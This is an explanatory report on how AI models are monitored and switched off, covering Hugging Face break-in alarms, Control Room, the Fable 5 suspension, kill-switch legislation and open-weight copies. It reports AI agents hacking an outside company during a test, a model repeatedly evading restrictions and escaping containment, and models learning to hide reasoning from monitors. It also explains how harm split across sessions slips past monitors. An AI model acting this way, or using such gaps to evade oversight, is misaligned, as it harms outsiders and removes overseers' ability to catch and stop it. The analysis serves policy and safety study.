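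OpenAI combines several of these methods. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes first, then a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Starting with the check that needs the least computation makes sense, because watching everything closely takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company's expanded monitoring needs about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers. At that rate, monitoring 10 million sessions would take about as much computation as running another 2 million.

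Monitoring a model's reasoning can also make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. If training penalises a model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this, but discovered in the spring of 2026 that it had accidentally trained on models' reasoning in a fraction of its runs. When it later added a blocking classifier to its training environments, it modified the classifier so that models would have less incentive to evade it.

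### The alarms before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI found that its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the monitor was not running on those tests. OpenAI had mostly used this kind of monitoring on the coding agents its staff use, and had closely watched only the "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned what its agents had done about a week after the break-in.

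The finding is plausible, but OpenAI revised its monitoring after the incident, and recognising a known attack is easier than recognising a new one. It is also unclear whether an earlier alarm would have been enough, because OpenAI already had several warnings. In late May, a team saw agents on the message board and the internet but did not get the matter escalated. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance.

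Ordinary security tools also raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July. The staff let the tests continue after the first alarm and resumed them two days after the second. Only the alarm on 19 July made the company stop the tests.

OpenAI has since changed what its staff must do when an alarm sounds. The system is meant to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts summon responders at any hour. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI also wants evaluations to stop automatically if nobody answers, and Axios reports that the company eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

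At Anthropic, too, human reviewers have dismissed valid warnings as false positives. Automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but the reviewers left them in use too long. Babcock and colleagues had warned about this kind of mistake in 2017.

Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. Its later searches were much larger, but they found the January incident only months after it happened. A review like that can help a company fix its models, but it comes too late to serve as a tripwire.

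### Ten dangerous sessions in 10 million

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if dangerous sessions are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions a day and 10 of them are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. That produces 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so a person who investigates an alarm has less than a one in 1,000 chance of finding anything dangerous.

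A second check can examine only the sessions the first flagged. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| Stage | Dangerous sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
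| Still flagged after the second check | about 8 | about 100 | about 1 in 13 |

If each alarm takes a person ten minutes to investigate, the first monitor alone creates about 1,670 hours of work a day, enough for more than 200 people on eight-hour shifts. Three people could handle the alarms that remain after the second check. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be unworkable with about 210 new alarms every half hour, but practical with two or three.

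With the second check, two dangerous sessions get through each day instead of one. The reduction in false alarms depends on the two checks making different mistakes. A teacher preparing a class on malicious software may set off both classifiers for the same reason. If such cases were so common that the second check kept half of the false alarms, 5,000 would remain.

Hugging Face staff set off a false alarm of this kind while investigating the break-in. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the classifiers on hosted models could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone preparing one, so they blocked the investigators' requests. The investigators switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own infrastructure, where the hosted models' developers could not monitor the work.

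The example probably makes monitoring look more effective than it is. Anthropic's monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 caught 50 per cent of malicious behaviour by the company's own account, and only 8 of 40 specially designed attacks in every trial, according to Axios. Dangerous sessions may also be much rarer than one in a million. Anthropic's search of 481 million records confirmed four incidents of unauthorised access, about one per 120 million records. At that rate, a service with 10 million sessions a day would have a dangerous one about every 12 days, and the two checks would raise about 1,200 false alarms in that time. But the search may have missed incidents, and customers who set out to do harm would make dangerous sessions more common.

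How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what each alarm does. Wrongly blocking one tool call in each of 10,000 sessions, out of 10 million, would annoy some customers, but most could try again. Wrongly suspending 10,000 accounts every day would be much worse, especially for businesses that rely on the model. Developers can therefore use a sensitive monitor to block single actions, but need stronger evidence before they shut down an account or a whole service.

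### Can an alarm arrive in time?

A correct alarm does little good if nothing stops the agent. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an outside service from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody ended it by hand.

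In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job needs permission each time it asks the model for more output, and the system refuses if someone has marked the job as stopped. The delay arises because the servers briefly store earlier permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report. Depending on the risk, a monitor can pause a job itself or only raise an alert. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse every request it covers until it is working again.

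The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out nearly five actions a minute. At that pace, they would complete about three more actions in 35 seconds, 150 in half an hour and 730 in two and a half hours. Stopping agents within 35 seconds would prevent nearly all of a long attack like that one, but not the harm from a single action, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger. A monitor can prevent that harm only by blocking the tool call before it runs, based on the information available at that moment.

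### Harm that no single step reveals

A monitor that checks one action at a time may miss a break-in made up of steps that are ordinary for an agent, such as installing a package, looking up a password and contacting a website. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use after it repeatedly got around restrictions, and built a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the session if the alarm is false.

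OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious, and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards.

Following a whole session still does not help if the harm is spread over many sessions, as it was when the agents on the July message board divided up the work. People can also divide a harmful project between several accounts. If a project has 20 parts, and each has a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. But whoever investigates the alarm will see a fragment that looks harmless, and may reasonably close the case.

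The company hosting the model is in the best position to connect the fragments. It can look for accounts that share payment details, or for the same unusual text in sessions that should be unrelated. The furniture company can do this only for its own agents. But if someone divides the project between two hosting companies, neither has all the fragments.

### What hosting adds, and the copies it leaves out

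An early keeper with one machine could have studied it far more closely than any host can study a single session. But a host can improve a monitor once and use it on every later session. It can also search old records when it learns about a new kind of misbehaviour, as OpenAI did when it reviewed millions of past training and test runs. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that customers of a closed model see its outputs and tool calls but not its internal activity. This means only the host can use probes, and customers have to trust it to do so.

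The company that hosts a model may not be the one that developed it. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Anthropic depends on AWS for whatever it sees of Claude's sessions. Watching all sessions also means reading, at least by machine, much that people consider private, so some customers may choose to run their own copy of the model.

An open-weight copy has only the monitors that its operator installs. A conscientious operator can monitor its copy well. The hospital with its own server, for example, could use probes, which it could not do with a closed model. A criminal or a thief with stolen weights can leave the monitors out. The licensee of a licensed copy may run monitors, but the developer usually cannot see the results.

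Hosting also helps only if the host monitors the agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own systems, where the company could have monitored all of them.

Hugging Face, the target of the break-in, announced it three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. The company has since improved its detection so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An alarm at the target works whether the attacking model is hosted, open-weight or stolen, but it goes off only after the attack has begun.

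## Who can switch off a model that is served over the internet?

Hugging Face could block the attacking agents from its servers but could not stop them from running. Only OpenAI, which hosted the models, could do that. A host can use software to stop a model entirely or in part.

### From one key to every instance

Suppose the furniture company's invoice agent starts sending threats to customers. The model's developer can revoke the agent's access key, and the API will refuse its next request. If the company has other keys, the developer can suspend the whole account. It can also throttle the account by answering fewer of its requests. If throttling had limited the break-in at Hugging Face to one action every ten minutes, it would have taken four months instead of two and a half days. That would have left plenty of time for somebody to notice, but throttling does little to prevent harm that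 takes a single action.

| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a key | Every program that uses the key | The customer's programs with other keys |
| Suspend an account | All of that account's requests | Other accounts, including any that the same person opened under another name |
| Throttle | Most requests in a given period | The rest |
| Restrict an ability | One kind of work, for all customers | All other work |
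| Withdraw a model from the API | All customers' use of that model | Other models, and the developer's own use of this one |
| Halt every hosted instance | The developer's own use as well | Copies on computers that the developer does not control |

Customers can also have their own switches, which let them act without waiting for the model's developer. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, has a product called Agent Kill Switch that targets the resources agents need, according to Axios.

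Withdrawing a model from the API has no effect if the model was never offered through it. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use at OpenAI, so the company deactivated it and encrypted its weights. Nobody can start an instance from the encrypted weights without the key. Encryption also preserves evidence that deletion would destroy, but whoever holds the key can reverse it.

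### How Fable 5 disappeared on a Friday night

The largest known use of an off-switch on a public model came in June 2026, on the orders of the US government. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On Friday the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Several public records show how quickly the models went away (all times are US Eastern):

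- 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic receives the order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
- 8:50 p.m.: Anthropic's status page announces the suspension, as recorded in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).
- 9:01 p.m.: the programmer Simon Willison can still use Fable 5.
- 9:26 p.m.: AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) preserves the notice.
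- 9:59 p.m.: the API refuses Willison's request and tells him to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that had been sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. One greeting got a cheerful reply and the next got an error, so for this user the switch-off took no more than about a minute. The whole process took a little over four and a half hours, and the rest of that time presumably went to reading the letter, deciding how to comply and telling partners.

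Cloud hosting caused little delay. AWS posted its notice about four hours after the order arrived. But this was an easy case, because Amazon's own researchers had written the report that alarmed the government, so the company had little reason to resist.

The order did not apply to US citizens and permanent residents, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka calls this an uncomfortable irony because Anthropic, out of concern for privacy, does not collect that information. A host can switch off a specific key, account or model, but it can't block only one group of people if it has no way to identify them. Blocking users by nationality would also have caused problems for customers. In *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, the law firm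 Steptoe imagines global firms sorting their lawyers by citizenship to decide who may use which tool.

The two sides disagreed about whether there had been an emergency. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, said that a trusted partner had found a serious way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

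Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws. It later tested eight other models on the most worrying item in the report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw, and all eight could produce it, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If those tests are right, the shutdown removed very little danger, because anyone who wanted the same help could get it from another model.

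A much smaller measure ended the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming work than before. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, among other things. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

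### Is an answer sent abroad an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never used one so broadly.

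The model's weights are the clearest example of an exportable technology. But customers never receive the weights of a hosted model, so an order covering only the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees. To restrict customers' use, the government had to treat sending a question and receiving an answer as an export too.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions the letter's legal basis. Under the export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if somebody "releases" it to them. The Commerce Department had said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted foreigners from all countries.

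The government's best argument is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. A rival could extract some of a model's abilities this way without seeing its weights. The essay replies that people can also, with a lot of effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as releasing the source code. Rozenshtein found the legal basis more plausible, since some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled information. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if the controls already covered it.

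Anthropic obeyed the controls on the first evening, while saying publicly that it disagreed. One company sued on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. The controls succeeded in getting the model switched off, but nobody settled whether the government had the right to impose them.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would replace such improvisation with a specific power. The announcement, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), said the bill was needed because Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" and because of the Hugging Face break-in.

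The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. It doesn't define "shut down", but the term evidently doesn't mean deleting the weights, because a company that receives an emergency order must preserve them.

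The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency. It would have to consider graduated responses, including slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities and moving customers to an earlier version. The June dispute ended with roughly this kind of response, and such rules might have made it the first one tried.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must first determine that one of these has happened:

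- A model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- A model hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last item has no minimum level of harm, so a determined official could apply it to a fairly ordinary malfunction. But the list is also narrow, because a serious risk doesn't justify an order until something has gone wrong. The June withdrawal would probably have failed this test, since Commerce acted on a report by researchers who had got around some safeguards, not on evidence that Fable 5 had done damage or pursued a goal of its own.

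The bill applies to AI systems whose developers used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 25 days at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from its models. A company with $50 billion a year in revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could in principle pay the fine and carry on.

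Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it is still pending when this Congress ends in January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three more recent proposals that are not law either, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which avoids having to withdraw one that customers already depend on.

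### Would it reach downloaded copies, or the Hugging Face agents?

The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". This clearly includes the API of a company like OpenAI. It also seems to include a large cloud company that sells access to somebody else's open-weight model, if it earns enough from those sales. The bill does not cover a hospital that runs a copy on its own server, or a criminal who runs one on a rented computer without customers, because neither offers the model to anyone else.

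The bill is harder to apply to a developer that only publishes weights. The developer would argue that a download is not "similar" to a hosted service, since the user ends up with the model itself, and it would probably be right. A developer that publishes weights and also sells access through an API could come under the bill, but it could stop only the copies it hosts. If the bill also required it to be able to "stop inference" on downloaded copies, it could not comply.

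The drafters apparently saw part of this problem. Homeland Security must update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, taking into account how companies make weights available. It could therefore extend the rules to developers of open-weight models later, perhaps by setting requirements they must meet before publishing the weights.

The White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models has a similar gap. It leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

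The bill's other important limit is that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test. OpenAI could therefore argue that the bill excludes the whole episode. The government could answer that, because Hugging Face had never agreed to take part, the break-in was outside the test even though the agents' assignment was part of it. The bill also describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and by then this environment was plainly no longer controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so either interpretation is possible.

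The exclusion makes sense for a model that resists a simulated shutdown in a laboratory, because companies might stop running such tests if a bad result could lead to a federal order. A better version would exclude only what stays inside the test, so that any effect on outsiders is covered.

The bill may fit the incident awkwardly because its drafters could not have had the incident in mind. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and about a week before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, they could cite the incident.

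A government order would also have come too late. The break-in was over before OpenAI began to investigate. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so the government might not have received the report until early August, after OpenAI had deactivated the model.

### California's two attempts

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that did not become law. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any copy or modified version "controlled by a developer". This wording avoided the ambiguity in the federal bill. Developers of open-weight models had complained that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers, and SB 1047 would not have required them to.

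The same wording left the copies hardest to stop outside the requirement. But SB 1047 did cover training and models never offered to the public, so it would have applied more clearly than the federal bill to something like OpenAI's research model. It also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and size, whether or not anyone used them for anything risky.

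Two years later, Newsom took up the idea again. He issued an executive order on 18 September 2026, and five days later *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four people to advise on the recommendations the order calls for. Proposals "under consideration" include requiring companies to build an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models and placing independent inspectors inside the companies. Neither is yet a requirement, and the announcement does not specify which copies a shutoff would have to stop. The definition that Newsom vetoed would be a reasonable starting point for the experts.

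### What stops when the model stops

The June withdrawal caused less disruption than it might have, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few organisations could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models also remained available. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) described the withdrawal as the first time a government had blocked access to a model already in service.

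Some customers noticed only failed requests, which Netlify, a website host, reported the next morning, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Cosmic, which makes software for managing websites, automatically moved all its customers' Fable 5 agents to Opus 4.8 and claimed "zero downtime" in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*.

Automatically replacing a withdrawn model serves customers well but makes containment harder. If the danger comes from what an agent is doing rather than from the model it uses, withdrawing the model achieves little, because the agent carries on with another one moments later. A harmful agent at Cosmic would have kept running too. Stopping an agent also requires stopping its program or suspending its account. Gartner advised firms not to rely on automatic replacements, and to pause work that could not tolerate a change in a model's safety behaviour.

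Shutting down all of a large developer's models would be much more disruptive. Suppose a hospital uses one of them to draft 600 discharge letters a day, saving staff ten minutes on each. If the model stops and there is no replacement, the staff have another 100 hours of work that day, or about a dozen extra shifts. Gartner says such work may "fail back" to humans, but this requires that the humans still work there and remember how to do it. The hospital could switch to another developer, but every other customer would try to do the same, and the remaining developers might not have enough chips to serve them all.

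Shutting down a model does more harm the longer it has been in service. In its first week, officials can withdraw it on weak evidence and do little damage. After two years, they might hesitate even with strong evidence, because they would be causing certain harm to prevent harm that is still only forecast. The graduated measures in the federal bill would help, particularly moving customers to an earlier version, if developers keep one ready that doesn't have the same fault.

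The switch could itself become dangerous. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the federal bill, arguing that a kill switch would cause doomsday rather than prevent it. That overstates the danger of a power that companies already have over their own services. But a standard way to stop every instance of a widely used model would be an obvious target for a hostile state, and the more hospitals and power companies depended on the model, the more an attacker would gain by shutting it down.

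### Who should hold the switch?

Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The secret letter, which gave no details of the danger, met none of these criteria.

The administration's opponents worried more about whom a president might favour. Adam Conner pointed out in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Neither had happened, but the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

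The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made the same complaint as critics on the left. In *The Fable Fiasco*, it said that an executive order issued earlier that month had expressly ruled out mandatory approval of new models, and that the letter to Anthropic amounted to mandatory approval.

After a government has ordered a company to switch off one model, a request may be enough to restrict another. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI might have agreed without the earlier order, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. The government approved a wider launch in July. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for such requests, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

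The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on the June letter in some respects. The Secretary would have to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend the order in a federal appeals court if the company asked for a review. But this protection is weaker than it sounds. A company can first petition the same Secretary who gave the order, who has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force meanwhile and has no expiry date, whereas Conner wanted any such restriction to be temporary and wanted Congress to be able to override it.

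An emergency power has to work before a court can hear the case, because an agent can do a lot of harm in the meantime. The bill could let an order take effect at once and lapse after, say, two weeks unless a judge extended it. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, so under that rule the government would have had to show its evidence to a judge.

Governments outside the United States had no say. Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that Washington could cut off projects in their countries. They can reduce that risk by building or buying models at home, or by running open-weight models on their own computers, which adds copies that can't be cut off this way.

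## What can be done about copies the developer does not control?

A downloaded model keeps working through a dispute between its developer and a government because it can run offline without the developer. Anyone who has the file can copy it, share it or train the model further. Further training changes the numbers in the file, so a search for exact duplicates of the original would miss the new version. The developer can release a safer version later but can't make anyone switch to it.

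*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor misuse, improve the safeguards, choose who has access or withdraw the model. The model may have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. Some open models refuse very little to begin with. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks when the nonprofit SaferAI tested it on offensive hacking and on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

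Meta lost control of a model in this way in 2023. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, and some of the links disappeared, but by the middle of March hobbyists had the smallest model running on laptops. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2.

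LLaMA was too weak to be very dangerous, and the leak did little obvious harm. But each approved researcher had received the complete file, so any one of them could make the model available to everyone.

### Three to seven months behind

Open-weight models, which people can download, are now much closer to the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days since a public closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

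Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 177 days before 3 December. Less than six months after the US government's order led to that model's withdrawal, an American company let anyone in the world download Ergo, which has the same overall score, and nobody can withdraw the copies. The score doesn't measure the skill at finding software flaws that worried the government, so Ergo may be less dangerous in that respect.

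Estimates of the gap in hacking ability are mostly a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model on its cyber index. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, likened GLM-5.2's cyber ability to that of a closed model released four months earlier, but judged its overall ability to be about six months behind. These differences partly reflect the choice of tests and models. All the estimates count from a closed model's public release, and developers may have had equally strong models in private for some time before that.

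### How many copies are there?

Nobody knows how many copies exist outside the developer's control, and published download counts are a poor guide. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reports 3 billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen family and more than 300,000 models that other people have derived from it. Darth Sahara's *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026) cites Hugging Face statistics showing 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's autumn report put the number of derived models at just over 170,000. A single user may also download the same file many times, for example when an automated system fetches it every time it starts.

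Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1 per cent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Even so, strong models spread quickly. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* recorded 410,100 downloads of GLM-5.3 within about a month of its release, an average of more than 13,000 a day. At that rate, removing the file after one day would have been too late. If only one download in 100 left a lasting copy, about 4,100 copies would remain.

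Researchers can also estimate how far open models have spread by searching for machines that serve them. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day search, conducted with the company Censys, for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using models locally. The search found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. On nearly half of the machines, the models could use tools. The security company Cyera later estimated the number of machines at roughly 300,000, according to NewMaxx (2026) in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*.

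These searches miss every machine that is kept private, which is Ollama's default setting. They also reveal little about the strongest models. The most common size in the SentinelLABS data was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is at least 200 times larger. But the data show how hard it would be to find everyone responsible. More than half of the machines were on the kind of network that serves homes, and SentinelLABS could not determine the network type for nearly a fifth. It concluded that no central action could turn all these machines off.

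### If a shutdown reaches 99 copies in 100

Suppose a dangerous model has 1,000 independent copies, and governments can stop each one with probability 0.99. On average, 10 copies survive, and the chance of stopping all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If 1,000 instances instead depend on one control point, such as a developer's API, and that control point works with probability 0.99, the chance of stopping them all is 0.99.

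| | 1,000 independent copies | 1,000 instances behind one control point |
|---|---|---|
| Average number still running | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that all of them stop | about 0.00004 | 0.99 |
| Chance that none of them stops | practically zero | 0.01 |

The average number of survivors is the same, but the control point stops either all of the copies or none of them. To have a 0.99 chance of stopping every independent copy, the governments would need to miss no more than about one copy in 100,000.

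Real copies are not fully independent, because a cloud company might host 200 of them and stop them all with one decision. The copies that survive would also disproportionately belong to owners who want to misuse the model, since they have the most reason to hide it. A hospital, by contrast, would probably obey an order to delete its copy.

Whether ten remaining copies matter depends on the danger. Stopping 99 per cent of the copies could remove most of a spam problem, but one copy may be enough if the model can help someone shut down a power grid. The remaining copies can also multiply. If their number doubles every month, ten become more than 1,000 within seven months.

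### What happened with worms and botnets

People have been trying to remove unwanted software from other people's computers for decades. Conficker, a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in late 2008, infected millions of them and made them into a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker controls. The worm got its instructions from a changing list of internet addresses, so a group of companies and researchers worked out the list and registered the addresses first, and the attackers lost control of the botnet. Yet when Hadi Asghari and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology examined the cleanup in 2015, nearly a million machines were still infected. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

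WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread around the world in May 2017. Before doing any damage, it checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped if it did. A security researcher registered the address, which prevented most new infections, but versions without the check soon appeared. If a developer published an open-weight model with software that checks for permission before it starts, somebody would soon remove that check too.

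Police had more success with the botnet Emotet. In January 2021 they took over its servers and used them to send infected computers an update, which removed the malware that April. The update worked because the computers still took instructions from those servers. By November, criminals had rebuilt the botnet.

Each of these efforts helped most where the copies depended on something central. A computer infected with Conficker was much less dangerous once nobody could send it commands, but a surviving copy of a model is as capable as before, and its owner can give it instructions directly. Many owners of infected computers also failed to remove the worm even though they had good reason to, whereas people who have downloaded a model usually want to keep it.

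Large models are easier to find than worms, which can run on a home computer without its owner noticing. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too big for that. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (问舟, 2026) puts the model's weights at about 5.6 terabytes in a standard 16-bit format and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits per weight, far too much for a consumer graphics card. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, uses only about 103 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but AMD explains that different tokens use different parameters, so all of them have to stay in memory.

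The hardware needed to run a capable model becomes less of an obstacle over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. A small model might then have much the same abilities as a different, larger model that had alarmed people a year earlier.

### Can a model set up its own copies?

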